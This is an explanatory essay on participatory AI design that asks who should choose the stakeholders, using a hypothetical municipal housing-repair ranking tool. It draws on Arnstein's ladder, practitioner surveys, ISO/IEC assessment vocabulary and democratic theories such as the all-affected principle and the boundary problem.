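# Participatory AI design: who chooses the stakeholders, when consensus is reached, and whether an external body should certify the process

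## What is participatory AI design, and what does it leave undecided?

Participatory AI design is the practice of developing an AI system together with people it will affect and giving them influence over decisions about it. These people may be workers whose jobs the system changes, patients, or city residents. They might help decide what problem the system should address, what data it may use, or whether to build it at all. The practice descends from participatory design, a tradition of software development that began with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s. It also draws on 1960s American arguments about citizens' say in public planning.

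*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, each project needed a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, the conditions of use or the oversight of the system. Mushkani excluded projects that only ran user tests, in which people try a product so that its designers can learn where it fails, but the designers remain free to ignore what they learn.

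### Origins in Scandinavian workplaces

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to examine new computer technology from the workers' point of view. The resulting project ran from January 1971 to the first half of 1973. It produced technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, *User Participation*, 1994). Kristen Nygaard, who had helped create the first object-oriented programming language, worked with the union's leaders and members. According to Kuhn and Winograd's *Participatory Design*, this collaboration led to a national agreement giving unions the right to take part in decisions about workplace technology.

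Projects in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975–79) and Denmark (DUE, 1977–80) followed. The DEMOS researchers assumed that better analysis could not resolve the conflict between workers and employers, and proposed a procedure for negotiating over computers. In UTOPIA (1981–84), researchers and the Nordic Graphical Union designed page make-up and image-processing tools for newspapers. Formal system descriptions proved too abstract for the printers, so the team built mock-ups, with paper boxes for a mouse and a laser printer, and the printers showed how they worked by doing their tasks. Some newspapers tested a pilot system, but the vendor ran short of capital before finishing a commercial product.

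UTOPIA, which served one union's members, also raised an early version of the question of whom to include. Newspapers also employed perforator typists, mostly women, who keyed in the journalists' text, and other researchers had argued that these typists could take over some of the printers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of that view in the work agreements the project approved, and they concluded that UTOPIA had supported the printers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Bødker, who had worked on UTOPIA, likewise noted in *Creating Conditions for Participation* (1996) that journalists and managers had significant interests in the outcome. Bødker also described a problem in the design projects of the 1990s, where a few users joined without their peers' backing, management kept the final decision, and everyone then treated what those few said as the view of "the users".

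Who should take part depends partly on why people want participation. Bjerknes and Bratteteig list three reasons that were in print by 1977: better knowledge of the work, more realistic expectations (and so less resistance), and workplace democracy. A designer who only wants knowledge can consult just a handful of skilled users, but if the aim is democracy, everyone whose work will change, including typists, has a claim to be heard.

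In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue for applying the Scandinavian principles to today's AI. They mostly limit the argument to systems that developers build on top of large general-purpose models, because no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training such a model.

### An example: ranking housing repairs

Suppose tenants report faults in their homes to a municipal housing office, which can order landlords to make repairs. The office receives more requests than its caseworkers can handle, so it hires a software vendor to build an AI tool that ranks them by urgency. Caseworkers will start at the top of the list each morning, so a tenant near the bottom may wait weeks for heating. The ranking also determines which landlords the office pursues first. It affects neighbours too, since a leak that is ranked low can damage the home below.

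All of these are *stakeholders*, meaning people or groups that can affect an AI system or are affected by it. The neighbours are *indirect stakeholders*, because the tool affects them although they never use it. A *participant* is a stakeholder, or someone standing in for one, who takes part in the process. Perhaps fifteen of several thousand tenants will come to a workshop, and a housing charity may speak for some of the others. The *process owner* is the organisation or team that sets up, pays for and runs the participation, in this case the housing office.

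### How much influence? Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of participants' influence comes from city planning. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation and had seen a great deal of it change nothing. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts what officials called participation into eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had over the result. The right-hand column below applies the rungs to the repair tool.

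| Rung | What happens | In the repair project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on a committee to win their support | The office puts tenants' names in its press release |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" the participants | Workshops teach tenants to look after their flats |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A leaflet explains the ranking |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | A survey asks which repairs matter most |
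| 5. Placation | Citizens advise, officials decide | Two tenants join an advisory panel |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate and share decisions | Office and tenants' association must both approve the ranking criteria |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold the dominant say | Tenants have most of the votes on the board that approves the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A tenants' organisation hires the vendor and manages the tool |

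Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. In her example of therapy, one of the bottom two rungs, housing officials steered tenant groups towards clean-up campaigns and away from asking why a broken window took three months to replace in winter.

Arnstein's examples from two cities show how consultation differs from partnership. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that a large meeting was "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff. They also won a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences.

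Consultation sometimes changes a plan. Denver's planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. But Arnstein objected that consultation alone gives citizens no assurance of such a result. In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent AI papers and found that most of the work stayed on the lower rungs, where people are informed or consulted.

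Not everyone agrees that a project should always aim for a higher level of participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter scale (consult, include, collaborate, own) and says that ownership need not be the right goal for every project. The International Association for Public Participation, whose own scale is widely used, holds that the right level depends on a project's aims, time and resources, as Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues note in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*. That seems reasonable for a small change to a form, but it also suits process owners who would rather not share a decision.

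Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder treats the powerful and the powerless as uniform groups, when neither is. Tenants could hold every seat on the repair tool's board and still all come from one well-organised estate. Arnstein reported a similar pattern from a 1968 federal staff study, in which upwardly mobile working-class residents took part and the unemployed, the young and the poorest were largely missing.

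### A method that makes users the judges

Stimson and Raper (2024), in *Participatory AI*, turn the Scandinavian principles into a procedure for software teams. They start from the Waterfall Method, a standard sequence of requirements analysis, design, development, testing and maintenance. In ordinary practice a Product Owner keeps the product true to its specification. Stimson and Raper hand the judgement to end users at each stage:

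- In requirements analysis, designers and users learn from each other, and the users decide whether the product meets the criteria.
- In design, the analyst and the architect defer to users on how well the design reflects the requirements.
- During development, the team revises prototypes in response to feedback from users and other stakeholders.
- Testers show users how products break, and watch how users handle the prototype.
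- After launch, users who wish to can join periodic checks.

Participants choose how much they do at each stage, and the team lets those who skip a stage return later. This would be at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and arguably delegated power. Stimson and Raper report no trial of the procedure and illustrate it only with a hypothetical accessible website, so it is best read as a proposal.

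The proposal is a useful example because it gives users so much authority yet still leaves many decisions to whoever runs the process. In the repair project, the housing office would have to decide who takes part, what counts as agreement, when to stop, and who checks the process.

Stimson and Raper say that a project should begin with stakeholder mapping, which means listing the people with something at stake, but they do not say who should make the list. Project leaders chose the stakeholders in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined. Stimson and Raper also define end users as the people a product would affect, but elsewhere say that only those who would actually use it can judge it. These two groups are largely the same for an accessible website, but they differ for the repair tool, because caseworkers use the ranking and tenants live with the results. A ranking that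 saves caseworkers an hour a day could pass all of the caseworkers' tests and still push tenants who write poor English to the bottom.

Stimson and Raper criticise value sensitive design, an older method that builds stakeholders' values into technology, for not saying what to do when those values conflict. Their example is a care home whose residents hold different worldviews. The objection is fair, but they offer no rule of their own. Tenants with damp bedrooms may want health risks ranked first, while tenants in a tower block want the broken lift ranked first. Both groups are end users, so letting end users decide does not settle the ranking. The office would need a *consensus rule* (a stated test for whether the group has agreed) and someone with the authority to apply it.

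They call for "multiple" feedback sessions and say that one at the start, one at the end, or both is not nearly enough, but they don't say how many to hold or how to tell when to stop. Voluntary attendance makes this harder to judge. If four of the fifteen tenants come to the fifth workshop and raise no objections, the office may conclude that the design is finished, when the other eleven have grown tired of coming.

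Stimson and Raper leave the question of who checks to future work. They suggest that an "ethical" standard might one day show that affected people had been involved in a product's design. They also expect external auditors to check whether the finished system meets requirements such as transparency and fairness. These are separate jobs, since an auditor could find the repair tool's ranking fair without learning how the office treated the tenants in its workshops.

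### The vocabulary of checking

The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. An *audit* gathers evidence about a process or product and evaluates that evidence objectively against requirements set beforehand. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that the process or product meets those requirements. *Accreditation* is a third party's formal statement that a certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent. If the housing office announced that its own workshops met a standard, that would be a *declaration*.

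The definition of a third party therefore matters. ISO/IEC defines a first-party assessment as one done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or by a consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is done by a person or organisation with a user's interest in the thing, including groups that represent users. A third-party assessment is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

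AI researchers often mean different things by "third party". In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, contractors working for the developer are second parties, and a third party must have no contract with the developer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. It tried out an assessment method on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Applied to the repair project, the three usages classify the same assessor differently.

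| Who checks | ISO/IEC | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own project team | First party | First party | Not a third party |
| A consultant the office hires and directs | First party | Second party | Third party |
| A firm the office pays but does not control | Third party | Second party | Third party |
| A tenants' association with no contract | Second party | Third party | Third party |
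| University researchers with no contract | Third party | Third party | Third party |

ISO/IEC defines a third party by independence and interest, and does not mention payment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits in the United States, notes that some people would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, while others would say the audit is not external because the company pays for it. The tenants' association has good reason to examine the process closely, but it is a second party. ISO/IEC's vocabulary has no term for a second party's statement of approval, and under that vocabulary the association could not issue a certificate.

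Any of these assessors would also need criteria. An auditor can establish that the housing office held three workshops and that fifteen tenants came. The auditor can judge whether that was enough only if someone has already written down whom the office had to invite, how it would recognise agreement and under what conditions it could stop consulting.

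## Who chooses the stakeholders today?

The organisation building the AI system usually chooses the stakeholders. The evidence for this comes from a survey of practitioners, several sets of interviews and reviews of published projects. Most of it comes from people already interested in participation, so it probably makes current practice look better than it is.

### In companies

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one specific system they had worked on, so their answers should reflect what happened more than what they thought ought to happen. When asked who determined the scope of stakeholder involvement, respondents could name several roles, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

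| Who set the scope | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developer team | 44% |
| Top executives | 35% |
| Internal legal team | 35% |
| Ethics owner (the employee responsible for ethics) | 14% |
| User-experience researcher | 9% |

User-experience researchers study how people use a product, so they are often the only staff trained to work with participants. They rarely chose the participants, although some of the companies may not have employed any such researchers.

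Of the respondents, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For 32%, the system affected people who do not use it, who would be the tenants in the housing office's project, and 11% had involved such people. Many more respondents, 58%, had involved typical end users, and 23% had involved domain experts.

Kallina and colleagues then tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They ran separate tests for users, affected non-users and the public, found no significant difference in any of them, and concluded that expecting to affect a group does not lead teams to involve it. The gap between 28% and 4% is better evidence for this than the tests, which support it only weakly. Only about five respondents (4% of 130) involved the public, so the test for that group could miss even a large difference.

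The sample has limits too. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers screened for related experience, such as coding or interface design, and took respondents' word that they had worked on AI. The other 31 came through the researchers' LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit networks. Most respondents were men, and most were based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which may have attracted people who care about it, and Kallina and colleagues suspect that other practitioners involve affected people even less. The share of all AI companies in which developers decide could therefore be quite different from 44%.

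*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), an older study of commercial AI labs, is based on interviews with 12 people, nine of them industry practitioners, between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees often said that nobody in their company had clear responsibility for participation, and two said companies often brought in subject-matter experts instead of laypeople. ChatGPT came out during those interviews, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The 2025 survey suggests that the preference for experts has lasted, but it covers commercial AI development in general. Neither study shows how the largest labs choose participants now.

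### In published research projects

Most researchers who call their work participatory don't share the choice more widely. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of them. They found that project owners "often, if not always" decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each one played, how they interacted and whether they had to reach a consensus. In the housing project, the office could invite fifteen tenants, hear them, and then decide that it did not need their agreement.

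Delgado and colleagues extended the review to 80 papers in 2023. At least one interview quotation appears in both publications, so they seem to draw on the same interviews, and it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence. Project leads picked the stakeholders in nearly all of these projects, and in 47 of them they relied on assumptions about a person's or group's background. One interviewee described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects built relationships with stakeholder groups and used those relationships to help select participants.

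| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |
| Discuss early on how the participation should work | 0 |

Since no project asked participants at the start how the process should run, none gave them an early chance to say who was missing.

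The zero for ruling out AI may be an undercount, because the review only covered papers that described designing an AI system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Ajmani et al., 2026) points out that stakeholder feedback can lead an organisation to abandon a system, but that researchers are less likely to publish evidence about systems that never materialised. The low figure for the model probably reflects a more general pattern, since people in Mushkani's atlas took part in formulating the problem in 85 of 131 projects, but in training the model in only 16.

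In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 projects, selected for variety, recruited participants, and interviewed five AI researchers. Researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants did in five. In the rest, the two roles overlapped or the papers were unclear. Twenty-four projects recruited people who would use the system's output, but only 14 recruited people about whom the system would make decisions. For example, a project building a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, partly because they were hard to engage and partly because their connection to the tool was less direct. Twenty projects did not document recruitment for every group, so an outside auditor could not have determined from the published record how those choices were made.

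All five of those researchers relied heavily on personal networks. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) found that participation brokers, who stand between a machine-learning system and the people who use it or are affected by it, also recruited mostly through organisations they already knew. This makes sense because a tenant who would ignore an email from a university may well answer one from a housing charity, but the charity then controls who hears about the project. One researcher told Kim and colleagues that their team often made cold calls because staying with existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests".

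Even when software drafts the list of stakeholders, people still have to edit it. For *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, researchers used a language model to list the stakeholders of a tool that screens job candidates. Partly to keep their survey manageable, they then cut the list to four: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the hiring company. They left out labour unions and advocacy groups, which the model had also named.

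### Getting a say without an invitation

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people whom project owners seldom think of as participants. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. The term covers activists, AI practitioners, and people whose posts or labels become training data, so it only partly overlaps with indirect stakeholders.

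Several interviewees had lost their say because a company used their work for something other than what they had agreed to. "Sabrina" (the names are pseudonyms) moderated an online community as a volunteer and knew that its content was training language models. She could either accept this or leave the community. "Fiona" took a paid job as a content moderator after recruiters described the work as slightly challenging, then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She hadn't realised that her work was also training an AI system.

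Some interviewees had gained or regained a measure of control:

- "Falen", who annotates therapy sessions for a mental-health AI company, can turn down a distressing session and ask for another.
- "Katie", a data annotator, stopped working on a task when she realised that she was tagging photographs of border crossings. She later became a data-rights activist.
- Fiona started a support group for other moderators.
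- "Sean", a researcher building tools for farmers, consulted the farmers at every major step and used agricultural advisers as go-betweens.

Falen can control her own work by turning down a task, but she can't control what the company builds. Sean's farmers influenced the design only because Sean could find them and chose to ask. "Maddie", who trains models on public datasets, saw no way to ask everyone who had contributed to one. Contributors who can't be asked are left with collective pressure. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers' strike and the Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest Reddit's data deals.

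Twelve interviews can show that these routes exist but not how often they work. The interviewees were recruited through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so they were unlikely to include people who never learned that their data had been used to train a model.

### Why the lists are narrow

Some limits come from above the project team. Public-sector interviewees told Delgado and colleagues in 2021 that legislation had mandated the use of AI risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how to use a tool but not whether to use it. In the 2023 paper, one interviewee said children affected by a system had no say because the law does not let them make decisions. Industry researchers had to fit participation to senior management's performance targets. Academics worked around short grants, semester-long projects and the need to publish for tenure.

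Money and time also affect who gets left out. One researcher in the recruitment study by Kim and colleagues had excluded a stakeholder group because the logistics, including ethics-board approval, could have added years to the project. The researcher regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

Commercial interest is harder to excuse. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 58% of respondents said they involved stakeholders to understand their needs, and only 11% to give agency to the people affected. Eight of the ten interviewees thought what stakeholders told them might conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said stakeholders' views might clash with what managers or colleagues already believed. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press.

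Teams that cannot reach the people affected, or cannot afford to, often use proxies. Delgado and colleagues found teachers role-playing children, actors trained to play patients, and technology-company employees representing their own demographic groups. Other projects asked people for their preferences and trained a model to vote on their behalf. One interviewee who built such a model found that participants' priorities changed a great deal during the exercise, which makes it unclear whose preferences the model would go on to represent. Proxies also make it harder to see who chose the stakeholders. For example, a housing office could pick a charity worker to speak for tenants, then record that it had consulted "tenants".

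### The process owner's case for choosing

These studies mostly criticize process owners, but owners have a reasonable case for choosing the participants. None of the studies compared systems built with participants chosen by the owner to systems built with participants chosen by someone else, so it is not clear that owners' choices lead to worse systems. The argument therefore has to rest on the reasons for letting owners choose.

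One reason is that the owner knows what the system does, what data it uses and where it will run, and nobody can draft a first list of stakeholders without a rough idea of these things. This knowledge also helps to focus the discussion. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that participants gave much clearer feedback when a product team had set goals for the conversation. Another recalled that a general discussion of AI models lacked focus and that the company saw no useful result. But knowing the system is different from knowing its effects. The housing office's vendor knows which data fields go into the ranking, while a tenants' association may know which tenants never report faults because they are afraid of their landlord.

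The owner also pays, and lists of stakeholders tend to grow. One researcher working on public-sector systems named agencies, a state department, courts, judges, attorneys and IT contractors for the same kind of project. The owner has to keep the list within a budget, while a body that writes the list without paying for it has little reason to keep it short. Longer lists and more meetings also take up participants' time. An interviewee in both of the Delgado papers objected that people who joined in every decision would have no life left. These are good arguments for letting the owner decide *how many* people take part, but much weaker ones for letting it decide *which* people, because an owner who chooses the members can leave out those most likely to object. A practitioner in the study by Groves and colleagues recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants,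 and a company willing to ask for that could instead invite different people from the start.

Legal responsibility is probably the owner's best argument. If the repair ranking discriminates against some tenants, they will complain about the housing office, not the fifteen people who came to its workshops. It would seem unfair to hold the office responsible for a design that other people had imposed on it. Legal duties can also encourage involvement. The 28% of Kallina and colleagues' respondents who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked that as their second most important reason. That involvement can mean asking experts to approve the system, though, as one interviewee's team did to avoid breaking the law. But legal responsibility mainly supports the owner's right to make the final decision about the system. The housing office could listen to tenants it had not selected,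 reject their advice, and still be responsible for the result.

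## On what principle should someone count as a stakeholder?

If the housing office should not choose its own critics, it needs a rule for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. Management theory and political philosophy offer conflicting rules. The table applies five of them to the repair-ranking tool.

| Who counts | Tenants who report faults | Neighbours | Future tenants | Landlords | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
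| Anyone who can affect the project or is affected by it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those with the most power, legitimacy and urgency | Middle rank | Low rank | Low rank | High rank | High rank |
| Everyone the decision affects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, commercially |
| Everyone the decision binds | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone affected, in proportion to their stake | Large say | Depends on the building | A say through a trustee | Usually a smaller say | Small say |

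### Affecting and being affected

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman made "stakeholder" a standard term in business strategy in 1984. Stakeholder theory, as Ajmani and colleagues summarise it, describes a firm as a network of obligations and defines whom it owes in two ways. The wide definition covers anyone who can affect the organisation's pursuit of its purpose or is affected by that pursuit. The narrow definition covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. The housing office could not run the repair project without its funders, caseworkers and vendor, but it could easily run it without any particular tenant.

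The wide definition includes people for two different reasons. A landlord counts because they can delay the office's repair orders in court, while the neighbour below a leaking pipe counts because the office could harm them. A business planning its strategy should watch both, but the ability to disrupt a project is a poor reason for having a say in it.

Software engineers inherited the same mixture. Kallina and colleagues quote an international engineering standard under which a stakeholder has "a right, share, claim, or interest" in a system, so a vendor with a share and a tenant with a claim both qualify. Value sensitive design instead sorts people by whether they use the system, so caseworkers are direct stakeholders, and tenants, neighbours and landlords are indirect ones. The indirect category helps a team notice people whom user testing would miss. Ajmani and colleagues report the criticism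 that such a broad category can hide marginalised people. In the repair project, for example, it puts a tenant who writes poor English in the same group as the owner of forty flats.

In *Who's at stake?* (2025), Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues studied 194 UK government documents on technology policy, mostly from 2017 to 2022. They compared how the documents used the word "stakeholder" with whose views were cited, and found that companies dominated the contributions. They argue that the word, which comes from betting, draws attention to people who hold a stake and away from people whose lives are at stake.

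### Ranking by power

Freeman's wide definition produces a long list of stakeholders. In 1997, Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed ranking them by three attributes: *power*, the ability to impose one's will on others; *legitimacy*, others' acceptance of the person's claim as proper; and *urgency*, how quickly the claim needs an answer. The more of these attributes a person has, the more attention managers give them.

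The vendor has power, legitimacy and urgency, since it controls the code, holds a contract and has a delivery date. A large landlord with lawyers, property rights and a repair order about to fall due also has all three. A tenant without heating has a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. The neighbour below has no urgent claim until the pipe leaks, and future tenants can't press a claim at all.

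Mitchell, Agle and Wood were largely trying to explain whom managers notice, and their explanation seems plausible. But if the office used it to choose participants, the office would be listening to the people it already finds hardest to ignore.

In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Parthasarathy and colleagues add a fourth attribute, harm, which they take from earlier work on AI projects. One of their examples is software that predicts whether prisoners awaiting trial will commit further crimes. Two attributes are enough to qualify as an important stakeholder, and they count these prisoners because the software could harm them and their claims are urgent. Without the harm criterion, the prisoners would have only one of those two attributes, urgency.

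Adding harm as a criterion helps, but a group can still rank higher because it is powerful. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) supports nearly the opposite approach. It argues that people who are exposed to an AI system's risks but have no say over them depend on the decision-makers and are in danger of being dominated by them. On that view, a tenant's lack of power is a reason to include the tenant.

### Everyone affected, or everyone bound?

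Political philosophers have a more direct rule, the *all-affected principle*, which says that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, connects it to a Roman legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren thinks the principle expresses a basic intuition about what democracy is for, since people without a say are subject to forces they can barely control.

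This principle clearly includes the neighbours. It may include whole districts too, because AI systems affect neighbourhoods and communities as well as individuals, as Kaminski and Malgieri point out in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*. An estate whose repairs always rank low may decline for everyone who lives there, including people who never report a fault. Future tenants also count, because most of the people who will rent these flats in five years are already alive, and the ranking may decide whether they move into a damp bedroom. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the principle does not require us to involve people who live several generations from now, because we cannot affect them.

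The difficulty is that almost everything affects someone. The repair tool affects local plumbers, taxpayers and the vendor's shareholders. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the test to people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. A winter without heating would meet that test and a small change in the vendor's profits would not, but someone would have to judge many cases in between.

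The main rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone whom a rule binds. Its supporters reason that consent is needed most where people can be compelled. In the repair project, the office can compel the landlords and any caseworkers who have to follow the ranking, but oddly, the principle may leave out the tenants, since nobody orders them to do anything. They count only if being subject to a rule includes having it decide one's request. The neighbours don't count under either reading.

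Choosing the rival principle would not keep the list of stakeholders local either. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* shows that both principles extend the franchise past national borders. States claim the right to prosecute people who counterfeit their currency anywhere in the world, so their laws bind foreigners abroad. Similarly, a repair order binds a landlord who lives overseas. Goodin argues that electorates follow geography because people who live close together interact more often, more deeply, with more certainty and on a wider range of matters. Nearness is still a good proxy for such interaction when the problem is a leaking pipe, but it is less reliable for software. If the vendor trains its model on this city's complaints and sells it to another city, the tenants there are affected too.

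Valentini objects in *Who Should Decide?* that being affected by a decision is often no reason to have a vote on it. Candidates for a university post are deeply affected by the choice, yet it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, including whose interests they should consider. The distinction applies to a landlord with forty unsafe boilers, who has a lot to lose if gas leaks go to the top of the list. The office should treat that landlord fairly, but it does not have to give the landlord a vote on how dangerous gas leaks are.

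### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, so everyone with a stake, and no one else, has some power. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options matters to their interests, which they understand broadly as human flourishing. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a stake. They see equal votes in national elections as the special case in which everyone's stakes are roughly equal.

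They also show how this would apply to voting. Let *I(x)* be how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a given gain counts for more the worse off the person is. In a choice between *x* and *y*, that person's vote gets the weight |*f(I(x))* − *f(I(y))*|. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of *f(I)* across all voters wins the weighted vote.

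Suppose 100 tenants must choose between ranking repairs by health risk and ranking them by date of report. Thirty live in damp flats, and on some scale of wellbeing they would be at 9 under the health rule and 4 under the date rule. The other seventy would be at 24 under the health rule and 25 under the date rule. With equal votes, the date rule wins by 70 to 30. If *f* is the square root, each tenant in a damp flat has a weight of √9 − √4 = 1 and each of the others has a weight of √25 − √24, or about 0.1, so the health rule wins by 30 to about 7.

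Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that these numbers can't replace the vote, because they measure how much a choice matters to someone, not which option that person favours. The office may well know that the ranking matters most to people in damp flats without knowing which ranking they want.

They would not give experts extra votes, because technical knowledge does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests. The vendor's engineers, for example, would have to persuade the tenants. Where people cannot represent themselves, a trustee would use their share of the power for them, and the trustee should be whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. For future tenants, a tenants' association might be a better trustee than the landlord, even though the landlord will probably still own the building when they move in.

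The principle's weak point is that stakes are hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that measuring them requires a general theory of justice, and they do not claim to offer a ready-made method. The weights must also be worked out separately for each pair of options, so a proposal to put broken lifts first would need new weights. In practice the housing office would probably set them, and it could then steer the decision with little need to control who is on the list of stakeholders.

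In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss Goodin and Tanasoca's alternative, which gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over different decisions as they wish. The office would not have to estimate anyone's stake, but a tenant whose ceiling is falling in would get no more total voting power than one with a dripping tap.

### The boundary problem

Even if everyone agreed on a principle, someone would have to apply it before the group existed. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. According to Arrhenius, in *Democratic Boundary Problem*, they wrote very little about it until Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl took it up in the 1980s. In the repair project it goes like this:

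1. The office wants affected people, and not its own managers, to decide who takes part.
2. Some group has to make that decision, so someone must first settle who belongs to that group.
3. If a vote is to settle it, that vote needs voters, and the same question comes up again.
4. The first list therefore has to come from something other than a vote.

The all-affected principle picks stakeholders by a fact about them, whether the tool affects them, but that fact depends on how the team designs the tool. If the ranking counts complaints, it will hurt tenants who are afraid to complain. If it scores whole buildings instead of single flats, it will change how long the neighbours wait. The participants are supposed to help choose between these designs, so nobody can finish the list of stakeholders until the design is chosen.

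For this reason, Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that "everyone actually affected" is an incoherent test. Goodin argued that the coherent version includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome, which is nearly everyone in the world. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the "actually affected" version and considers how to specify the options people choose from. A fixed set of options would shorten the list of stakeholders. If the choice is between three ranking formulas, only people affected by at least one of them need to take part. But then whoever writes the options largely determines who participates, and here that would be the office and the vendor.

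The problem is probably less serious for an AI project than for a new state. The housing office already exists, answers to a city government, and can redo a bad list of stakeholders. It needs a reasonable first list and a way to correct that list.

### Ways to correct the list

One option is to treat the list as provisional. The office would publish it with reasons before design starts, let anyone left out object, and revise it whenever the design changes. This suits the problem because new designs affect new groups. But neighbours can't object to a list they have never heard of. And if they join in the third month, the team may already have decided to score flats one by one, so an objection has to be able to reopen earlier decisions. If the office rules on objections, it is also judging complaints about its own choices. Filling the places by lottery or open call would not avoid these problems,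 because someone still has to decide which population to draw from or where to advertise.

*Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), by the Swiss planning theorist Werner Ulrich, sets out twelve *boundary questions* for examining such choices, about what a plan takes into account and what it leaves out. Ulrich groups them under motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy, and asks each one first about how things are and then about how they ought to be. The table shows how a tenant might answer one question from each group.

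| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does the plan serve? | Caseworkers, who save time | Tenants in the most danger |
| Who controls the decision? | The office | The office, but tenants can block the criteria |
| Whose expertise counts? | The vendor's engineers | Also tenants who know which faults go unreported |
| Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A tenants' association |

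Tenants can answer these questions without technical training. Ulrich wanted ordinary people to be able to point out that an engineer's expertise in ranking models does not settle whose interests the ranking should serve. AI projects already use simpler questionnaires of this kind. The one in AEQUITAS's *Glossary* covers who is affected by a system, who has power over it and who has useful information about it. The weakness of such questions is that they only expose a disagreement. If the office thinks the tool should serve caseworkers, Ulrich's method does not oblige it to give way.

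Rights can settle some questions about who gets a say before the office knows anything about the design. Valentini cites Robert Nozick's example of marriage, in which rejected suitors may be deeply affected by someone's choice of partner but have no right to a say in it. Likewise, each tenant should decide whether the tool may use their medical records, even if using them would make the ranking more accurate for everyone else. These moral rights are separate from any legal right to take part.

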